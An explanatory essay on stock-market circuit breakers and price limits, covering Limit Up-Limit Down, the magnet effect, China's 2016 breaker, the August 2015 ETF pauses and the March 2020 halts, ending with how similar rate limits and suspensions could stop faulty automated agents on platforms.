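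*Limit Up-Limit Down* (LULD) keeps trades in individual shares and funds within a price band that moves during the day. The middle of the band is the reference price, which the LULD Plan defines as the average price of trades over the previous five minutes. The reference price changes only when that average has moved by at least 1%. For large companies' shares priced above $3, the limits are normally 5% above and below the reference price, according to Cboe's *Limit Up/Down FAQ*.

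Suppose a large company's shares have been trading at $100, so the limits are $95 and $105. A faulty program starts selling, and within seconds the lowest offer is $95. Nobody can trade below that price. If buyers accept the offers within 15 seconds, trading continues. If not, the exchange that lists the shares pauses trading for at least five minutes.

Now suppose the price falls by a steady $1 a minute.

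| Minutes since the fall began | Price | Average over the previous five minutes | Lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | $100.00 | $95.00 |
| 5 | $95 | $97.50 | $92.63 |
| 10 | $90 | $92.50 | $87.88 |
| 20 | $80 | $82.50 | $78.38 |

The average stays about $2.50 above the falling price, while the limit is $4 to $5 below the average. The 1% rule can raise the limit by up to a dollar, but the price still doesn't reach it, so the shares lose a fifth of their value in 20 minutes without triggering a pause. The price would need to fall by closer to $2 a minute to trigger one. The false-headline crash in Wang and Saxena's simulation didn't trigger the exchange pause for the same reason. The market-wide breaker measures from the previous close, which stays fixed, so a slow fall would trigger it, but only if the whole market fell.

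Overnight trading has its own price limits. Major US exchanges scheduled it to start on the evening of 6 December 2026, mostly to serve overseas investors, according to ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026). The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) sets temporary price bands for 9 p.m. to 4 a.m., based on the day's close and the last trade as of 7:45 p.m. The lower limit is 20% below the lower of these two prices, and the upper limit is 20% above the higher one. If a share closes at $100 and its last trade as of 7:45 p.m. is at $90, it can trade between $72 and $120 overnight.

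These limits stay fixed overnight, so even a slow fall can't go beyond them. Reaching one doesn't automatically pause trading, though the listing exchange can halt a share until the overnight session ends. The market-wide circuit breaker doesn't help at night because it starts monitoring the index at 9:30 a.m.

### What a halt can and can't do

A halt gives people time to check facts, as Nasdaq's did during the false United Airlines story in 2008. It also gives firms time to find a fault and cancel their remaining orders.

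A trading halt can bring in buyers. In the 2010 flash crash, the fastest traders could resell E-mini futures but could not hold them all. Pension funds and other large investors might have bought the rest at a low price, but their staff may need several minutes to notice a bargain and agree to buy it. The five-second pause that day was probably too short for them, even though prices recovered after it.

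*Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) compares some crashes to bank runs. In a run, people sell because they expect others to sell, even if they think the shares are worth keeping. A halt might stop the selling by giving them time to see that the company hasn't changed.

The main objection to trading halts is that some people have good reasons to sell right away. An investor who has to repay a loan that afternoon can't wait for the market to reopen. A halt also stops the trades that would show what shares are now worth, so everyone has less information. *Critical Market Crashes* points out that in 1987 some countries with strict circuit breakers, such as France and Switzerland, had some of the largest losses. This is weak evidence against halts, because those countries differed in many other ways.

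### The magnet effect

The *magnet effect* is a rush to trade before an expected halt, which pushes the price towards the threshold. Suppose 100 investors each plan to sell 1,000 shares over the next hour. The market is down 6.5%, and they know that trading will stop at 7%. If they all sell within the next minute instead, the market has to absorb the same 100,000 shares 60 times as fast. This drives the price down to the threshold and triggers the halt.

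*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) gives a mathematical model of why investors might do this. In it, optimists and pessimists disagree about how much a stock will earn, and the optimists borrow money from the pessimists to buy more shares.

Borrowing is fairly safe while the market is open, because the optimists can sell as the price falls and repay their loans. They can't sell during a halt. An optimist who has borrowed $100 to buy $200 of shares can't repay the loan if the shares lose more than half their value before trading resumes. Investors in the model won't accept even a small risk of this, so the optimists have to pay off their loans by the time the halt begins. To do so, they sell shares to the pessimists, who buy only at a price they consider fair.

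A simplified calculation shows what this does to prices. Suppose the shares would trade at $97 without a halt and at $90, the pessimists' valuation, once a halt begins. If the chance of a halt is *p*, the price beforehand is roughly

97 × (1 − *p*) + 90 × *p* = 97 − 7*p*.

Far from the threshold, bad news might raise *p* from 1% to 3%, which lowers the price by 14 cents. Near the threshold, the same news might raise *p* from 20% to 60%, which lowers the price by $2.80. The lower price then makes a halt even more likely.

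The model therefore predicts that volatility and trading both rise sharply as the market approaches the threshold, and that large falls become more likely than large rises. Chen and colleagues report that market data support these predictions. According to the summary of their paper in Marginal Revolution's *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023), a breaker can make investors better off if much of the trading it prevents is irrational speculation, and worse off if investors mostly trade to share risk.

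### China's four-day circuit breaker

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on 1 January 2016. If the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, rose or fell by 5%, trading stopped for 15 minutes. At 7%, the market closed for the day.

On 4 January, the first trading day, the index hit the 5% threshold for a halt at 1:12 p.m. Trading resumed 15 minutes later, but by 1:33 p.m. the index was down 7% and the market closed. On 7 January trading first halted at 9:42 a.m., and the market closed at 9:58, about a minute after trading resumed. According to the World Economic Forum's *What just happened to China's stock markets?* (2016), the market was open for only 14 minutes that day. BOFIT's *Weekly Review 1/2016* (2016) reported that the regulator suspended the breaker that evening and said it had amplified volatility. The same thresholds would have stopped trading 20 times the previous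 summer.

This looks like a textbook magnet effect, but prices might have fallen as quickly without the breaker. Jian, Zhu and colleagues tried to separate the two possibilities in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*. They used second-by-second records of CSI 300 futures to examine how prices behaved as the index approached the threshold. They then did the same for a period without a breaker, when the index also fell far enough to have triggered one.

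As a halt approached, sudden jumps in price, especially downward ones, became significantly more likely, which didn't happen in the period without a breaker. The chance that the price would fall from one moment to the next did not rise, and ordinary volatility stayed about the same. Near the threshold, traders also wanted to trade more, while the number of waiting orders they could trade against hardly changed.

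These results only partly match the model of Chen and colleagues, which predicts rising volatility. The difference may be smaller than it looks, because Jian and colleagues removed jumps from their measure of volatility. A bigger weakness is that the breaker existed for only four trading days. Jian and colleagues argue that no major economic news explains the falls, but investors were also worried that week about a weakening currency and the approaching end of a ban on sales by large shareholders.

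Other research on China reached different conclusions. *Do Circuit Breakers Impede Trading Behavior?* also used intraday data and found no magnet effect between the 5% and 7% thresholds. Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, found that the halts added to volatility and made prices slower to reflect new information. China also has daily price limits for individual shares, and *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) reports that these calmed trading instead of attracting it. Price limits are milder than halts because people can still trade within them.

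### Funds without reliable prices

On 24 August 2015, US shares opened sharply lower after falls abroad. In the first 15 minutes, shares in more than 20% of S&P 500 companies fell at least 10% below their previous close, according to SEC staff. The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reports 1,278 halts under Limit Up-Limit Down and attributes them all to 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds like SPY, which hold a basket of assets. Some halts probably affected ordinary shares, though, because Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs* quotes Mary Jo White, then head of the SEC, as saying only that "many" of the halted securities were such products.

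As with E-minis, traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket by buying the cheaper of the two and selling the other. They can't do this reliably when some of the shares in the basket aren't trading.

Suppose a fund holds equal amounts of 50 stocks, and ten of them have stopped trading. If those ten might be worth anything from 80% to 100% of their last price, the value of the whole fund is uncertain by 4%. A trader who normally earns a few cents on a $100 fund share will offer much less for it, or stop buying. The fund's price can then fall well below the value of its basket and trigger a halt in the fund too. White said that some funds did trade at sharp discounts to the value of their holdings.

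Prices were missing partly because of the halts, but also because many shares listed on the New York Stock Exchange opened late. The Trade reported that the SEC's study attributed the problem to both, but Nadig (2015), in *Key Findings on the SEC’s August 24 Data Dump*, described the study as factual, with little or no conjecture. Nobody has measured how much of the disruption the halts caused.

In *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, SEC economists Gerig and Murphy (2016) examined which funds paused. Of the 1,569 funds trading that morning, 302 paused at least once. Gerig and Murphy studied 926 funds in detail, comparing that morning with the previous four Mondays.

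The quarter of funds with the largest increases in trading was 7 times as likely to pause as the quarter with the smallest, and the quarter that lost the most waiting orders was 5 times as likely to pause as the quarter that lost the fewest. How closely a fund normally followed the S&P 500 made the biggest difference. The quarter that followed it most closely was 21 times as likely to pause as the quarter that followed it least. An investor who wanted to get out of the whole market quickly would choose the funds that follow it closely. A fund's size made no consistent difference.

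Wider limits didn't prevent the pauses. Of the 231 funds that paused in the detailed study, 180 first did so before 9:45 a.m., when the limits were twice their normal width. But the study treats a pause as a sign that a price had moved sharply, so it can't show whether the pauses made prices move further.

### The four halts of March 2020

The current market-wide circuit breaker first halted trading in March 2020, as Covid-19 spread. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), by US exchanges and other self-regulatory bodies with advisers from trading firms, gives the details.

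| Date | Halt began | Lowest point of the S&P 500 that day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m., one second after opening | −12.2% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The working group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without harming it. Prices became less volatile after trading resumed, and every share in the S&P 500 reopened within 15 minutes of the end of the halt. The group also found no evidence of a magnet effect, noting that the index had fallen past 7% after each halt and then stopped falling at various levels, none of them 13%.

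A magnet effect, in which traders rush to sell because they expect a halt, would speed up the fall to the 7% threshold. Where the price settles afterwards is therefore weak evidence of whether the effect occurred. In March 2020 the S&P 500 fell by at least 6% on five days, and on four of them it went on to reach 7%. A magnet effect could have caused this, but so could investors' fear of the pandemic. On 16 March the index reached the threshold too soon for anyone to study the fall that led to it.

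The SEC agreed that the halts had apparently done no harm but considered the evidence on whether they calmed the market inconclusive. Volatility is normally highest when the market opens and then declines, so it would probably have fallen after the three morning halts anyway. Volatility in some smaller companies' shares seemed to rise after a halt.

A study by WFE, the exchanges' international trade association, offers better evidence against a magnet effect because it covers trading just before the halts. It used detailed records of trades and quotes for companies near the cut-off for inclusion in the S&P 500. Traders held back from aggressive trading right before the halts, when a magnet effect should have made them hurry. On average, share prices stabilized and selling pressure eased once trading resumed. But exchanges have an interest in showing that their safeguards work, and the study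 covers only four halts, all within ten days of the same crisis.

### Why the cause is hard to establish

Halts happen only when prices are already falling fast, so researchers can't measure their effect simply by comparing days with and without them. Suppose the market is down 7% when trading stops, down 9% after it resumes, and down 5% at the close. A supporter can credit the halt with the recovery and a critic can blame it for the further fall, because neither can show what would have happened without it.

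A market-wide halt also stops trading in every share at once, which leaves no unaffected shares for comparison. Jian and colleagues used another period for comparison instead, but investors' mood and the news also differed between the two periods. Researchers can simulate the same crash with and without a halt, but they have to assume how traders will react to the halt, which is what is in dispute.

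Exchanges halt individual shares often enough to allow a better test. They could give a random half of shares a 5% limit and the other half a 7% limit for a year. If shares with the 5% limit started falling faster once they were down around 4%, and the others only once they were down around 6%, that would be good evidence of a magnet effect.

### Designing a halt

The distance between thresholds may matter as much as their level. Results were worst when the threshold for closing the market was close to the first threshold.

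| Halt | First threshold | Threshold for closing the market | Time from reopening to closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, 27 October 1997 | 4.5% | 7.2% | 24 minutes |
| China, 4 January 2016 | 5% | 7% | about 6 minutes |
| China, 7 January 2016 | 5% | 7% | about 1 minute |
| US, four halts in March 2020 | 7% | 20% | Never closed |

This fits the reasoning behind the magnet effect. An investor who sees trading resume at −5% knows that another small fall will stop them from selling until the next day. After the 1997 halts, market officials thought that the low thresholds, the small gap between them and the threat of closure might have added to the selling. In 2016 an SEC advisory group cited China's experience when it suggested raising the first US threshold back to 10%. The MWCB Working Group rejected the idea after March 2020. Three closures in two countries are too few to show what the best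 gap would be.

There is less evidence on how long a halt should last. The first US halts lasted one or two hours, and exchanges shortened them as their systems became faster. A short halt is easier on people who need to sell, but gives buyers less time to respond. The US and Chinese circuit breakers both used 15-minute halts with very different results, so length alone doesn't explain what went wrong in China.

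Halts also need to cover linked markets, or traders will move to whichever one is still open. In March 2020, staff at CME had to manually stop E-mini trading after hearing about each halt on a conference call. This took about a minute, during which traders bought and sold about 4,400 contracts. Options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades that had gone through after the halts began.

The limits for E-minis and shares didn't match either. Before three of the four halts, E-minis had fallen overnight to their 5% limit, so investors couldn't tell from their price how much lower shares would open. CME has since changed this limit to 7%, the same as the first threshold for shares. It also lets E-minis resume five minutes before shares do, so investors can see an E-mini price before they trade shares.

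Exchanges usually reopen with an auction. They collect orders and find a single price at which as many shares as possible can trade. If few buyers have returned, that price may be far too low, so some exchanges set a range for the auction price and extend the halt if the price would fall outside it. In March 2020, trading in funds on these exchanges was less likely to pause again within half an hour than trading in funds on Nasdaq, which only adopted this method later. The exchanges list different funds, which may explain part of the difference.

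### Halts on other platforms

A social network or mail system that compares an agent's activity only with its recent average will miss slow growth, just as Limit Up-Limit Down misses a slow fall. Suppose a platform suspends any account that posts at three times its average rate over the previous hour. An account that posts 50% faster each hour never triggers the rule, but after a day it is posting almost 17,000 times as fast as when it started. Adding a fixed limit on the posting rate would catch it.

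Companies outside finance also need to coordinate halts across their services. If a company blocks a faulty agent from its mail system but not its chat service, the agent can continue on chat. They rarely need to halt everything, though. Exchanges sometimes have to stop the whole market because share prices affect each other, but a mail system can usually suspend one account and leave the rest running.

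A timed halt works better for a market than for a faulty program. After 15 minutes, investors may have calmed down or learned that a story was false, but Knight's program would have gone on buying. A platform should therefore keep a runaway agent suspended until someone has found the fault.

Exchanges and mail systems also differ in how they reopen. An exchange benefits from letting orders build up during a halt, because buyers and sellers can trade with each other in the reopening auction. Emails don't offset each other in this way, so a mail system that holds a flood of them also needs to delete the unwanted ones before it restarts.

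A magnet effect requires someone who expects the halt and gains by acting before it. Tay's reply loop did neither, so a known limit on its posts wouldn't have made it post faster. But the effect could appear when many users share one allowance. If a company's staff share 10,000 AI requests a day and can see that only 500 are left, some may rush to submit work they had planned for the afternoon, which would use up the allowance sooner. Giving each person a separate allowance would remove the reason to rush.
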